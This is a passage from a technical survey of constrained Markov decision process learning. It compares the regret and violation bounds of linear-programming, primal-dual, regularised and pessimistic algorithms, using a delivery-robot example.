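For large K, the two algorithms have the same bound on positive-part regret and violation, S√(AH⁴K) up to logarithms. The bounds differ in the term that does not grow with K. For OptCMDP-bonus, Efroni and colleagues give this term as S²AH⁴(NH + S), where N is the largest number of states that one action can lead to. In the earlier example, with S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and N = 10, this term is 440 million, compared with about 413,000 for OptCMDP. If we ignore constants and logarithms, OptCMDP's bound falls below the trivial limit of 10 per episode after about 107,000 episodes, and the bound for OptCMDP-bonus does so after about 45 million.

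This is because the planned values can be far outside the range of true values. OptCMDP plans in a genuine transition model, so its values are at most of order H. In OptCMDP-bonus, a bonus can be of order H√S when an action has been tried only a few times, and an episode can include H of these bonuses, so a planned cost can be as low as about −√S·H².

The proof handles this by splitting each planned continuation value into the true value, which is at most H, and the difference between the planned and true values. The true value leads to the usual bound. The difference is a planning error, and the proof multiplies it by the error in the transition probabilities, so this part shrinks faster as data accumulate. If X is the total gap between planned and true values over all episodes, the proof gives X ≤ u + v√X, where u includes the usual bound and v² is of order S²NAH⁵. X is therefore at most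 of order u + v². In the example, v² alone is 400 million.

### Why a linear program cannot simply clip

Without a budget, a planner can clip impossible values during backward induction. If the estimated reward from some step onwards exceeds the number of steps left, the planner replaces it with that number. If an estimated future cost is negative, the planner sets it to zero. True values respect the same limits, so the clipped estimates are still optimistic.

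Clipping would not restore the robot's constraint, because short trips with an estimated cost of zero also fit any budget, but it would stop uncertain actions from making room in the budget for others. Suppose the scrape probability is uncertain only for urgent parcels, whose estimated cost is −0.1 per short trip, and known to be 0.5 for ordinary ones. Sending all urgent parcels by the short route then appears to add 0.04 to the budget, raising it to 0.29. The robot sends ordinary parcels by the short route until it has used all 0.29, and causes 0.49 scrapes in total. With the urgent cost clipped to zero, it would cause 0.45.

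The linear program has no variables for state values, so it cannot clip them. Its budget constraint sums the estimated costs over the whole episode, so a negative cost at one step can offset a positive cost at any other. Helper variables cannot fix this exactly, as a small example shows.

An agent first chooses x or y. Both lead to the same state, where it chooses u or v. The estimated costs are −1 for x, 1 for u, and 0 for y and v. Choosing x and then u has a clipped cost of max(0, −1 + 1) = 0, and so does choosing y and then v. Averaging the two occupancy measures gives a policy that flips a separate coin at each step. Its expected cost at the second step is 0.5, whatever it chose before, so its clipped cost is

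½ · max(0, −1 + 0.5) + ½ · max(0, 0 + 0.5) = 0.25.

With a budget of 0.1, the two original policies are feasible, but their average is not. A linear program always allows a convex set of occupancy measures, even if it has additional variables, so no linear program can describe the feasible set here.

Efroni and colleagues left open whether some other polynomial-time algorithm can plan with clipped values under a budget, or whether the problem is computationally hard. They expected a solution to let OptCMDP-bonus match OptCMDP up to constant and logarithmic factors.

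Cassel and Rosenberg (2024) point out in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* that clipping isn't strictly necessary with finitely many states and no budget. It is much harder to avoid when a planner estimates transitions from features of the states, because the estimated probabilities can then be negative or sum to more than 1. The bound for OptCMDP-bonus is consistent with this, since in CMDPs with finitely many states the lack of clipping affects only the term that does not grow with K.

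Methods that combine the reward and the weighted constraint into one quantity can clip their optimistic values, because they don't plan with a linear program. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026), for example, computes these values by backward induction and clips them.

### Moving probability instead of adding a bonus

A planner can also keep values in range by putting the optimism into the transitions. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) does this for a problem without budgets. It subtracts the interval width from each estimated transition probability and sends the subtracted probability straight to the end of the episode, where the agent incurs no further loss. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) similarly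 adds artificial transitions to an absorbing state with the highest possible return.

This idea extends to budgets. Each ordinary next state gets probability max(0, p̄ − β), and the remaining probability goes to an extra state that gives reward 1 and cost 0 at every step until the episode ends. If the intervals hold, no reduced probability exceeds the true one. A run in this model is then like a run in the true environment that is sometimes diverted to the extra state, where it collects at least as much reward as it otherwise would have, and no more cost. Every policy therefore has at least its true expected reward and at most its true expected cost in the model, so π⋆ stays feasible.

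If the planner also limits the estimated per-step rewards and costs to between 0 and 1, every value lies between 0 and H without clipping the values themselves. The program is the one for a known model with one extra state, so it has about HSA variables. The transition probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of at most 4·Σβ, so OptCMDP's regret proof applies and gives the same bound up to a numerical factor, including the smaller constant term. This achieves what Efroni and colleagues hoped to gain from clipping, but it doesn't answer their question about planning with clipped values.

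For the robot, a short trip now has an estimated scrape cost of 0.4, so the plan is the same as OptCMDP's.

### Bonuses as the dual of optimistic models

Neu and Pike-Burke show that, without budgets, choosing an optimistic model and adding a bonus are the primal and dual of one optimisation problem. The primal maximises expected reward over occupancy measures and plausible models. The dual is

minimise V₁(s₁) over V, subject to

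Vₕ(s) ≥ rₕ(s,a) + Σₛ' p̄ₕ(s'|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s') + Bₕ(s,a) for every h, s and a, with V = 0 after step H,

where the bonus Bₕ(s,a) is the largest value of Σₛ' (p̃(s') − p̄ₕ(s'|s,a)) · Vₕ₊₁(s') over plausible distributions p̃.

To derive this, we attach a multiplier Vₕ(s) to each flow condition of the primal and collect the terms that contain qₕ(s,a). Their coefficient is

rₕ(s,a) + Σₛ' p̃ₕ(s'|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s') − Vₕ(s).

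For a given V, we can choose the best p̃ separately for each step, state and action, which replaces p̃ with p̄ and adds the bonus B. Because q can be any non-negative number, the maximum over q is finite only if no coefficient of q is positive, which is the dual constraint. Changing variables from q and p̃ to z makes the primal convex, so the primal and dual optimal values are equal.

The shape of the confidence set determines the bonus. If the set limits the sum of absolute errors to ε, the bonus is at most ε times the difference between the highest and lowest continuation values. If it limits the Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence to ε, the bonus is at most about √(ε × V), where V is the variance of the continuation value under the estimated model.

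The exact bonus never raises a value above the number of steps left, because the result is always the value of some policy in a real model. Many algorithms replace it with an upper bound that is easier to compute, such as H·Σβ, and Neu and Pike-Burke note that the values then need clipping. For the scrape cost of a short trip, the exact adjustment is 0.1, while H·Σβ gives 0.6.

### How far the equivalence survives a budget

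Neu and Pike-Burke do not consider budgets, but OptCMDP's extended program is an ordinary linear program, so strong duality still holds. With a price λᵢ on each cost, its dual is

minimise V₁(s₁) + Σᵢ λᵢαᵢ over V and λ ≥ 0, subject to

Vₕ(s) ≥ r̃ₕ(s,a) − Σᵢ λᵢc̃ᵢ,ₕ(s,a) + Σₛ' p̄ₕ(s'|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s') + Bₕ(s,a) for every h, s and a.

OptCMDP therefore has an equivalent form with a single bonus for each step, state and action, applied to the reward minus the costs weighted by their Lagrange multipliers. OptCMDP-bonus instead adjusts the reward and each cost separately, as if one model could be true for rewards and another for costs.

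The robot that can drive to a gate shows the difference. An open gate brings an extra reward of 1 and a scrape, so with multiplier λ it is worth 1 − λ more than a closed one. The data leave the probability of an open gate uncertain by 0.1 either way, so the exact bonus for driving is 0.1·|1 − λ|. The dual objective is 1.6 at λ = 0, 1.5 at λ = 1 and 1.6 at λ = 2. The minimum, 1.5, matches the extended program. At λ = 1 the bonus is zero because the planner gains nothing by changing the gate's probability.

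| Method | Planned reward of always driving | Planned scrapes |
|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate exact bonuses | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Extra absorbing state | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| OptCMDP-bonus, with H = 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

The exact bonus depends on both V and λ, so the planner cannot compute it from the data in advance and then solve the small program. It has to search for the right λ, recomputing the values and bonuses for each λ it tries.

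### Concave rewards and convex constraints

Brantley, Dudík and colleagues developed a similar algorithm, ConRL, at about the same time, in *Constrained episodic reinforcement learning in concave-convex and knapsack settings*. They assume that the transition probabilities are the same at every step and use the bonus

H · √( 2 ln(8SAH(I+1)k²/δ) / n ),

where n is the number of earlier visits to the state-action pair. This bonus has no sum over next states, because it only has to make π⋆ look at least as good as it is, and the true continuation values of π⋆ do not depend on the data. Efroni and colleagues' bonus covers every policy and can be larger by a factor of about √S.

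Total regret and violation are still of order S√(AH³K), up to logarithms. The values of the learner's own plan do depend on the data, which brings back the factor √S, as for OptCMDP. The proof assumes that these planned values lie between −(H−1) and H−1, but bonuses can push them outside this range and the program does not clip them. Efroni and colleagues allow for such values explicitly, which makes their constant large.

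ConRL also handles nonlinear objectives. It maximises a concave function f of expected total reward subject to g ≤ 0, where g is a convex function of the expected total costs. A designer could use g to keep the time spent in each part of a building close to a target. Underestimating a cost is then no longer always optimistic, because spending too little time in one part can also break the constraint. The planner therefore chooses each reward and cost within b of its estimate. Multiplying these choices by q makes the limits on them linear, as in OptCMDP, and the whole program convex.

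The best policy π⋆ remains feasible by a continuity argument. As we raise the estimates of one cost from c̄ − b to c̄ + b, the planned cost of π⋆ moves from at most its true value to at least its true value. Some estimates in between make the planned cost equal the true one, and the planner can choose them. If f and g change by at most L times the change in their inputs, the regret bound grows by a factor of L and the violation bound by a factor of L·I.

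### A hard budget for the whole run

In the knapsack setting, the agent has a total budget Bᵢ of each resource for all K episodes and must not exceed it. It can always skip an episode, which earns and costs nothing. Let G be the bound on ConRL's total regret and violation, and let B be the smallest of the budgets. Brantley and colleagues run the same algorithm with a slightly smaller budget per episode,

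(1 − ε)·Bᵢ/K, with ε = G/B.

The total cost is then at most (1 − ε)Bᵢ + G, which is no more than Bᵢ. To bound the reward lost by using the smaller budget, consider a policy that skips each episode with probability ε and otherwise follows π⋆. It stays within the smaller budget and loses at most εH of reward per episode. Adding ConRL's regret gives an average loss of at most 2HG/B per episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.

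This works only if B is larger than G, so the total budget must grow faster than √K. For the delivery robot, G is about 37√K, ignoring constants and logarithms, and a budget of 0.25 scrapes per episode gives B = 0.25K. The method therefore needs more than about 21,600 episodes. With 100 million episodes, it reduces the budget by about 1.5%. Cheung's earlier algorithm, TFW-UCRL2, needs a total budget of order K^(2/3) or more, but it was designed for a single long run, and the two guarantees are not directly comparable.

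Although π⋆ meets the budget only on average, no policy that adapts to past spending and never exceeds the total budget can earn more in expectation. Any such adaptive policy also meets the budget on average. Averaging its occupancy measures over the K episodes gives an ordinary policy with the same expected reward and costs, and π⋆ earns at least as much as any ordinary policy that meets the budget on average.

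A total budget still allows expensive episodes early on, as long as later ones cost less. It suits fuel or money better than crashes.

### Experiments on two grid worlds

Brantley and colleagues tested ConRL on two grid worlds with 30-step episodes, in which a random action replaces the agent's choice 10% of the time. In Mars rover, the agent has to reach a goal without hitting rocks. In Box, it pushes a box to a goal and incurs a cost of 1/30 for every step the box spends in a corner. Instead of solving the linear program, Brantley and colleagues planned with a Lagrangian heuristic, which turns the constraint into a penalty in the objective. One version of ConRL used value iteration in this heuristic, and the other trained a neural policy on episodes simulated in the estimated model.

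They compared both versions with two earlier methods for episodic tasks, RCPO and ApproPO, and averaged over 10 runs. The plots cover about 2,500 episodes of Mars rover and 800 of Box. ConRL solved both tasks in far fewer episodes than either method and had a much lower total cost. It also needed far fewer episodes than TFW-UCRL2 on Mars rover; the plot for that comparison runs to 100,000 episodes on a logarithmic scale. TFW-UCRL2 was too slow to run on Box.

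RCPO and ApproPO were not designed to explore efficiently, so part of ConRL's advantage probably comes from having any exploration bonus. Both tasks have ordinary linear constraints, and the experiments don't include a curved objective or a hard total budget.

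## Putting a price on the constraint instead: dual methods

Even the smaller program of OptCMDP-bonus has SAH unknowns, and the agent must solve it before every episode. Dual methods avoid linear programs by replacing each budget with a price λᵢ on its cost, so the agent can plan by backward induction with reward r − Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ. The agent raises a price when its plans exceed the budget and lowers it when they stay under it. Efroni and colleagues analysed two algorithms of this kind alongside OptCMDP.

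### A price that keeps a tally

The first, OptDual-CMDP, uses the same confidence set and the same optimistic estimates r̃ and c̃ as OptCMDP. In episode k it finds the best policy and plausible model for the current prices by backward induction:

Qₕ(s,a) = r̃ₕ(s,a) − Σᵢ λᵢc̃ᵢ,ₕ(s,a) + max over plausible p̃ of Σₛ' p̃(s'|s,a) · maxₐ' Qₕ₊₁(s',a').

This is extended value iteration, which works again because there is only one ranking of next states once the Lagrange multipliers are fixed. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, a full sweep takes about 2 million operations, while OptCMDP's linear program for the same task has 2 million variables.

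The agent then compares the planned cost Ṽₖ(cᵢ) with the budget and updates each price:

λᵢ ← [λᵢ + η · (Ṽₖ(cᵢ) − αᵢ)]₊.

The step size η is λ_max/(H√(IK)), where λ_max is an upper bound on the prices. This bound comes from slack in the budgets, so the method, unlike OptCMDP, assumes a positive Slater margin.

With one budget, the price is a running tally of planned overspending, multiplied by η. Adding up the updates gives

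Σₖ (Ṽₖ(c) − α) ≤ (final price)/η,

so if the price stays below a constant, planned overspending adds up to at most order √K.

The argument for reward starts from the fact that the planner could have chosen π⋆ and the true model. That pair never exceeds the budget, so

V⋆ − Ṽₖ(r) ≤ λₖ · (α − Ṽₖ(c)).

The planned reward can fall short of V⋆ only when the plan underspends, and underspending lowers the price. Following the square of the price from one episode to the next shows that these shortfalls total at most ηKH²/2, which is again of order √K. Estimation errors add the same amount as for OptCMDP. With the factor A restored, and up to logarithms and terms that do not grow with K, the bounds are

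- signed regret: S√(AH⁴K) + λ_max·H√(IK)
- signed violation: (1 + 1/λ_max) · S√(IAH⁴K).

Both arguments let overspending in one episode offset underspending in another.

### Small steps for the policy too

The second algorithm, OptPrimalDual-CMDP, doesn't search for the best policy at all. It evaluates the current policy in the estimated model, with exploration bonuses, and shifts probability towards the actions that look better:

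πₖ₊₁(a|s) ∝ πₖ(a|s) · exp(η' · Qₖ(s,a)),

where Qₖ is the policy's future reward minus its priced future costs. The price moves as before, except that the algorithm caps it at λ_max so that Qₖ stays bounded. Because the policy is fixed during evaluation, the agent can clip impossible values, which OptCMDP-bonus cannot do inside its linear program. This avoids the very large constant term in that algorithm's bound. The price is an additional regret term of order H²(1 + Iλ_max)√K.

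The strongest argument for dual methods is that they can handle large problems. A linear program over occupancy measures can't be solved in practice when the state is a camera image. A dual method only needs a way to improve a policy for a given reward, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can provide, including one that trains a neural network. Efroni and colleagues studied dual methods partly because many practical algorithms already used the Lagrangian but had no regret analysis.

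### Errors that cancel only on average

For the delivery robot, the right price of a scrape is 2. Suppose the robot knows the model and only has to find the price, starting from 0. With H = 3, K = 10,000 and λ_max = 3.6, the step size is 0.012. At first the robot sends every parcel by the short route, which causes 0.5 scrapes per episode, 0.25 above the limit. The price therefore rises by 0.012 × 0.25 = 0.003 per episode and reaches 2 after about 667 episodes.

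At a price of exactly 2, the planner is indifferent about ordinary parcels. Slightly below 2, it sends them all by the short route and the price rises by 0.003. Slightly above 2, it sends them all by the long route, the robot causes only 0.2 scrapes, and the price falls by 0.0006. One rise makes up for five falls, so the robot settles into a cycle of six episodes:

| Route for ordinary parcels | Episodes per cycle | Expected reward | Expected scrapes |
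|---|---|---|---|
| long | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| short | 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| average over the cycle | | 0.9 | 0.25 |

The averages are exactly those of the best policy, so the signed totals stop growing. The positive-part violation grows by 0.25 each cycle, or K/24 in the long run, and the positive-part regret grows by K/12. After 10,000 episodes, the signed violation is still about 167 scrapes, all from the initial climb, while the positive-part violation is about 556.

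Changing the step size would not help, because backward induction always returns a deterministic policy and the robot has only four. Each one either exceeds the budget or earns at most 0.8, and its excess and lost reward add up to at least 0.1. Any algorithm that plays only deterministic policies therefore has positive-part regret and violation that add up to at least 0.1K.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP can randomise, but it tends to oscillate around the solution. While the price is below 2, the share of ordinary parcels on the short route grows. Once that share exceeds one sixth, the price rises, and when the price passes 2, the share begins to shrink. When the share returns to one sixth, the price is still above 2, so the share keeps falling.

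Efroni and colleagues suspected that, at least for OptDual-CMDP, the weaker guarantee came from the method and not from their proof, and the robot example confirms this. They left open whether a different Lagrangian method could control the positive-part totals, and several now do.

### Making the price rise with the excess

The first answer was OptAug-CMDP, which Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, based on the augmented Lagrangian, a classical technique from constrained optimisation. In each episode the planner maximises

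V(π; r̃, p̃) − (1/2η) · Σᵢ [λᵢ + η·(V(π; c̃ᵢ, p̃) − αᵢ)]₊²

over policies and plausible models. The expression in square brackets becomes the next price.

Under an ordinary price, every scrape adds the same penalty, so the planner jumps from one extreme to the other. Here the penalty for one more scrape rises with the excess over the budget, and the planner stops adding scrapes when that penalty reaches 2. If the robot starts with λ = 0 and η = 100, it sends 23% of ordinary parcels by the short route and exceeds the budget by 0.02. The next price is 100 × 0.02 = 2, and in the next episode the robot sends exactly one in six ordinary parcels by the short route.

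OptAug-CMDP has positive-part regret and violation of order S√(AH⁴K), the same as OptCMDP, but it also needs to know in advance a policy that is strictly within budget and a lower bound m on that policy's slack. The agent first runs this policy until every later optimistic model is certain to leave some slack too. This takes on the order of S²AH⁴/m² episodes, or S²AH³/m if that is larger. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and m = 1, the first formula gives 4 million episodes, ignoring constants. The agent stays within budget during these episodes but can give up a lot of reward.

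The squared penalty also makes planning harder, because the objective becomes nonlinear and can no longer be solved with one linear program or one sweep of backward induction. Müller and colleagues use the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly replaces the objective with a linear approximation, solves the resulting MDP by dynamic programming and moves part of the way towards its solution. In their analysis, η can grow like k^2.5, where k counts the episodes after pre-training, and the planning error must shrink like 1/η. Under the standard Frank–Wolfe bound, the number of inner steps can then grow like k⁵. Practical runs may need far fewer steps, but the guarantee does not show that the method takes less computation than a linear program.

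### Smoothing both sides

In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues dropped the known safe policy and damped the oscillation instead. They add two terms to the Lagrangian: τ times the entropy of the policy, which rewards randomness, and (τ/2)·Σᵢ λᵢ², which pulls the prices towards zero. The problem then has a single solution, and both updates are still cheap. The policy update has the same exponential form as before, and the price update becomes

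λᵢ ← (1 − ητ)·λᵢ + η·(Ṽₖ(cᵢ) − αᵢ), kept between 0 and a cap.

Apart from estimation and step-size errors, a suitable measure of distance to the solution is multiplied by 1 − ητ in every episode. The policies themselves therefore converge, as well as their averages, which is called last-iterate convergence.

The solution is slightly wrong because the policy exceeds the budget by τλ when the price stops moving. For τ = 0.01, the price settles at 2.02, and the robot sends 23% of ordinary parcels by the short route and causes 0.270 scrapes. For τ = 0.001, it causes 0.252 scrapes. A smaller τ gives a more accurate solution but slower convergence.

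Müller and colleagues bounded the positive-part regret and violation over K episodes by order K^0.93, the first such result for a primal-dual method without a known safe policy. The bound grows quickly, since for a million episodes K^0.93 is about 380,000, while √K is 1,000. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, trace the slow rate to one step of the proof. That step bounds the violation of the regularised solution by terms of order 1/λ_cap and τλ_cap, where λ_cap is the largest Lagrange multiplier allowed. Making both terms smaller than ε requires λ_cap of order 1/ε and τ of order ε², and reaching error ε then takes about 1/ε¹⁴ episodes. The error after K episodes is therefore about K^(−1/14), and multiplying it by K gives K^(13/14), or about K^0.93.

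Tran and colleagues instead fix the cap at 2H·log(eA)/ζ, which is always above the regularised multiplier λ. The cap therefore has no effect at the solution, so the violation there is exactly τλ. A τ of order ε is then small enough, and the number of episodes falls to order 1/ε⁶.

### Letting the price jump while the policy moves slowly

Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached order √K for both positive-part totals without regularisation or a known safe policy. Their algorithm, CPD-PO, lets the price jump and changes the policy slowly, whereas OptDual-CMDP does the reverse. After each episode, CPD-PO sets the price to (H + 1)/ζ if the policy's optimistic estimated cost exceeds the budget, and to 0 otherwise. A policy optimiser built for rewards that may change arbitrarily then adjusts the action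 probabilities a little.

For the robot, ζ = 0.25 and H = 3, so the price switches between 0 and 16. If it is 16 in one episode out of eight, its average is 2, the correct price. The policy depends on this average, so the share of ordinary parcels on the short route can stay close to one sixth.

The high price is large enough to make overspending unprofitable. Suppose a policy exceeds a single budget by x. Mixing it with the policy that has slack ζ, in proportions ζ to x, gives a policy within budget, so V⋆ is at least ζ/(ζ + x) times the first policy's reward. Since V⋆ is at most H, the overspending policy's reward is at most V⋆ + Hx/ζ. Subtracting the penalty of (H + 1)x/ζ leaves at most V⋆ − x/ζ.

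Every episode therefore has a penalised shortfall of at least zero, apart from estimation errors, and an episode that exceeds the budget by x has a shortfall of at least x/ζ. The policy optimiser keeps the sum of the shortfalls at order √K. Since no shortfall is negative, they can't offset each other, and the bound applies to the positive parts.

With S states per step, the regret bound is of order (I/ζ)·S√(AH⁸K), and the violation bound is the same without the factor 1/ζ. The violation bound is larger than OptCMDP's by a factor of I·H², which is 100 for one constraint and ten steps. The learner also needs ζ as an input. In return, each episode requires only policy evaluation and local updates.

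### A safety margin that shrinks

A learner can also aim below the budget. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine regularisation with a margin that shrinks over time. In episode k, their algorithm FlexDOME plans with budget α − εₖ, where both εₖ and the regularisation weight τₖ decrease like k^(−1/6). If Φₖ is the distance to the regularised solution, then the violation in episode k is at most

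[ H^(3/2)·√(2Φₖ) + (4H/ζ)·τₖ − εₖ ]₊.

The reward lost is at most H^(3/2)·√(2Φₖ) + H·log(A)·τₖ + (H/ζ)·εₖ, so the margin reduces both violation and reward. Earlier algorithms used margins to offset the total violation, which is enough for signed totals. Zuo and colleagues choose a margin that eventually exceeds the other two terms in every episode. From then on there is no violation, so the positive-part total stays constant up to logarithms. The regret is of order K^(5/6), because margins of size k^(−1/6) add up to that order over K episodes.

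The constant is enormous. The proof applies only once the margin has fallen below ζ/2, and the bound includes a violation of H for every episode before that. This takes on the order of (H³C)³ episodes, where C depends on the number of states, actions, steps and constraints. Even with C = 1, that is about a billion episodes for a ten-step problem. The experiments used random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, and multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ to avoid excessive caution. Over five runs, FlexDOME's cumulative violation stayed nearly flat, while those of the ordinary primal-dual method and an earlier regularised one kept growing. These results are encouraging, but they were obtained with a far smaller margin than the theorem uses.

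Zuo and colleagues also state that about 1/ε⁴ episodes are enough to find a policy within ε of the best reward with no constraint violation. That count appears to leave out estimation error. Their bound on Φₖ divides the estimation error, which shrinks like 1/√k, by τ, and their guarantee depends on the square root of that bound. With τ of order ε, the square root falls below ε only after about 1/ε⁶ episodes, which is the rate Tran and colleagues obtain.

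### The last policy in large state spaces

A guarantee for the last policy matters most when the state space is large and the designer wants to deploy one neural network. Averaged guarantees apply only to a random mixture of past policies. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that a mixture requires storing every past policy, and that any one of them may exceed the budget by a lot. In small problems, the designer can instead average the occupancy measures in an estimated model and compute a single policy from the average. For the delivery robot, drawing at random from the six policies of the cycle is already equivalent to the best policy, because each episode contains only one decision about a parcel. When the states are images, nobody can write down the occupancy measures to average them.

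Tran and colleagues prove a last-iterate guarantee for an agent that has to explore a large environment. Their main case is the linear CMDP, where transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in d known features of the state and action. The agent estimates future rewards and costs by regression on these features, without building a transition model, and adds a bonus where it has little data. The exponential policy update accumulates every past estimate, so they compress each update into a policy with a fixed number of parameters.

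If the compression is exact and the agent reuses all its data, the number of episodes is of order

d³ · I⁴ · H¹⁶ / (ζ⁶ε⁶),

provided that the policy also has about d parameters per step. The number of states does not appear, but the other factors are huge. For 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with one feature per state-action pair, one constraint, ζ = 1 and ε = 0.2, this is about 10²⁵ episodes. Compression errors also matter: an error of e in each policy update adds about H^(5/3)·(e/ζ)^(1/3) to the final error, which is 0.46 for e = 10⁻⁶. The result establishes that such learning is possible in principle. In a small synthetic test with 15,000 policy updates, regularisation visibly reduced the oscillation. Tran and colleagues extend the theory to nonlinear function classes as well, with measures of the class's complexity in place of d.

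Two other papers from 2026 count gradient evaluations in discounted problems, without addressing exploration. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu and colleagues start from dual descent, which solves an entropy-regularised MDP almost exactly before each price update. Each price gives a bound on the best reward. Entropy makes the solution unique, so this bound varies smoothly with the price and gradient descent can minimise it. The last policy is within ε of optimal after about 1/ε² evaluations. If the algorithm instead takes only J policy steps between price updates, starting from a good initial policy, it needs about 1/ε^(2 + 3/2ᴶ) evaluations. That is 1/ε^3.5 for one step and 1/ε^2.75 for two, and it approaches 1/ε² as J grows. The 1/ε^3.5 rate also holds with linear function approximation if the features are expressive enough.

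Most earlier last-iterate results for discounted problems assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The new analysis doesn't need this assumption, which fails for tasks with a fixed starting state, like all the tasks considered here.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, do make the assumption, but their method works with standard training algorithms. They solve each augmented problem approximately by policy gradients and need about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. The objective is concave in occupancy measures but not in the policy's probabilities, so they use occupancy measures in the proof. The linear program is therefore part of the analysis, but the algorithm never solves it. On continuous-control tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments with safety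 constraints, the method performed about as well as heavily engineered baselines.

### Fewer episodes than the linear program

Liu and colleagues instead use prices to find one good policy from as little data as possible. When the policy may exceed the budget by ε, their bound is SAH³/ε² episodes, which is SH times smaller than OptCMDP's converted bound. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.2, that is 1 million episodes instead of 100 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

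The saving comes from the sharper proof for unconstrained problems, which requires continuation values to be independent of the current step's transition estimates. Solving the program with its budget row would break this independence, because later decisions would depend on the estimated cost of earlier steps. With a fixed price, later decisions don't depend on earlier costs, so the independence holds.

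The remaining dependence comes from the price, which the agent computes from all its data. So Liu and colleagues round the price to a finite grid after every update. They can then prove the error bound for each grid price separately and add up the failure probabilities. The grid has about H⁴/ε⁴ points, or 6 million in the example, but the bound depends on this number only through its logarithm.

The proof also has to cover every possible pattern of visit counts. The algorithm keeps the number of patterns manageable by updating its model only when the visits to some state-action pair at some step have doubled, and by re-estimating the transition probabilities only from data collected since the previous update.

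Within each episode, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Add a bonus to the estimated rewards and subtract one from the estimated costs. The bonus depends on the variance of the continuation value, and has no sum over next states.
2. Alternate T times between backward induction at the current price and a rounded price update, all inside the estimated model.
3. Play a mixture of the T resulting policies, and record the data.

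This averages out the oscillation before the agent acts. The paper's stated guarantee covers signed totals and the mixture of all episodes' policies, but its proof bounds the planning part of the violation by positive parts.

The two sample-size bounds differ in how the algorithm changes the budget. If small violations are allowed, it plans with α + ε/2. The best policy π⋆ then leaves a slack of at least ε/2, so the optimal price is at most 2H/ε even if the true constraints leave no slack. If the final policy may not exceed the budget, the algorithm plans with α − Δ. Tightening the budget by Δ costs at most HΔ/ζ in reward, so Δ can be ζε/(2H). The agent has to estimate costs to within about Δ, and replacing ε by Δ in SAH³/ε² gives

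SAH³/Δ² = 4·SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

In the example with ζ = 1, this is 100 times as many episodes as in the first case, apart from constants.

Both rates are optimal up to constant and logarithmic factors. The first matches the lower bound for unconstrained problems. For the second, Liu and colleagues use a lower bound for learners with a generative model. This bound also applies to online algorithms, because a generative model can simulate complete episodes.

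The method is less impressive computationally, because the theorem sets T to order H⁴/ε⁴. In the example, that means about 6 million backward inductions per plan, while the ordinary linear program has only 400 variables. The model changes only when a count doubles, so the agent needs only about 8,000 plans for a million episodes. With a single constraint, a bisection search over the grid should find the two neighbouring prices around the budget in about 23 backward inductions. The theorem covers only one constraint, and the paper leaves multiple constraints and function approximation for future work.

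### What remains of the linear program's lead

In 2020, only the linear-programming algorithms of Efroni and colleagues had bounds on positive-part totals. Dual methods now have them too:

| Algorithm | Positive-part regret | Positive-part violation | Prior knowledge | Last-iterate guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | √K | none | no |
| OptAug-CMDP | √K | √K | strictly feasible policy and its slack | no |
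| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | price cap of at least H/ζ | yes |
| CPD-PO | √K | √K | Slater margin ζ | no |
| FlexDOME | K^(5/6) | near-constant | Slater margin ζ | yes |

OptCMDP still has the weakest requirements. It works even when the constraints leave no slack. The other four algorithms assume a positive Slater margin and use it, or a bound on it, to set their Lagrange multipliers or the length of their pre-training. OptCMDP also has no step sizes or regularisation weights to tune, and its linear program directly finds any randomisation the policy needs. CPD-PO is the only other algorithm in the table that has √K totals and doesn't need a known safe policy, but its bound is considerably larger when episodes are long or the margin is small.

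The linear program no longer needs the fewest episodes to find one good policy. For a single constraint and small permitted violations, the method of Liu and colleagues needs fewer and, like the linear program, requires no slack. The linear program was never practical for problems too large for a table of states.

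## Staying within budget in every episode: OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+

The algorithms described so far can all exceed the budget in some episodes. A planner that is optimistic about costs underestimates them and usually plans to spend the whole budget, as OptCMDP did with the delivery robot. To stay within budget in every episode, the agent can run only policies whose cost fits the budget in every model consistent with the data.

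At the start, no policy passes this test. Suppose one of two routes always scrapes the delivery robot and the other never does, but the robot doesn't know which is which. The budget is 0.25 scrapes per episode. Any policy for the first trip takes one of the routes with probability at least one half. If that is the bad route, the expected number of scrapes is at least 0.5. A guarantee that covers the first episode therefore requires some prior knowledge.

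These algorithms usually assume that the agent knows a baseline policy π_b with expected cost α − m, where the baseline margin m is positive. A baseline that used the whole budget would leave no room to try other policies. For the delivery robot, always taking the long route is a suitable baseline, with m = 0.25.

AlwaysSafe (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) gets its baseline from the structure of the problem. According to Bura and colleagues, the designer must be able to separate the safety-relevant features from the rest of the model. For example, if the cost depends only on the agent's action, the agent can limit how often it takes costly actions without knowing which states they lead to. AlwaysSafe combines OptCMDP's optimistic choice of model with a heuristic tightening of the constraint. It never exceeds the budget, but it has no regret bound.

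### Pessimism as a penalty

The later algorithms share a design. In each episode the planner solves

maximise V(π; r̂, p̃) subject to V(π; ĉ, p̃) ≤ α,

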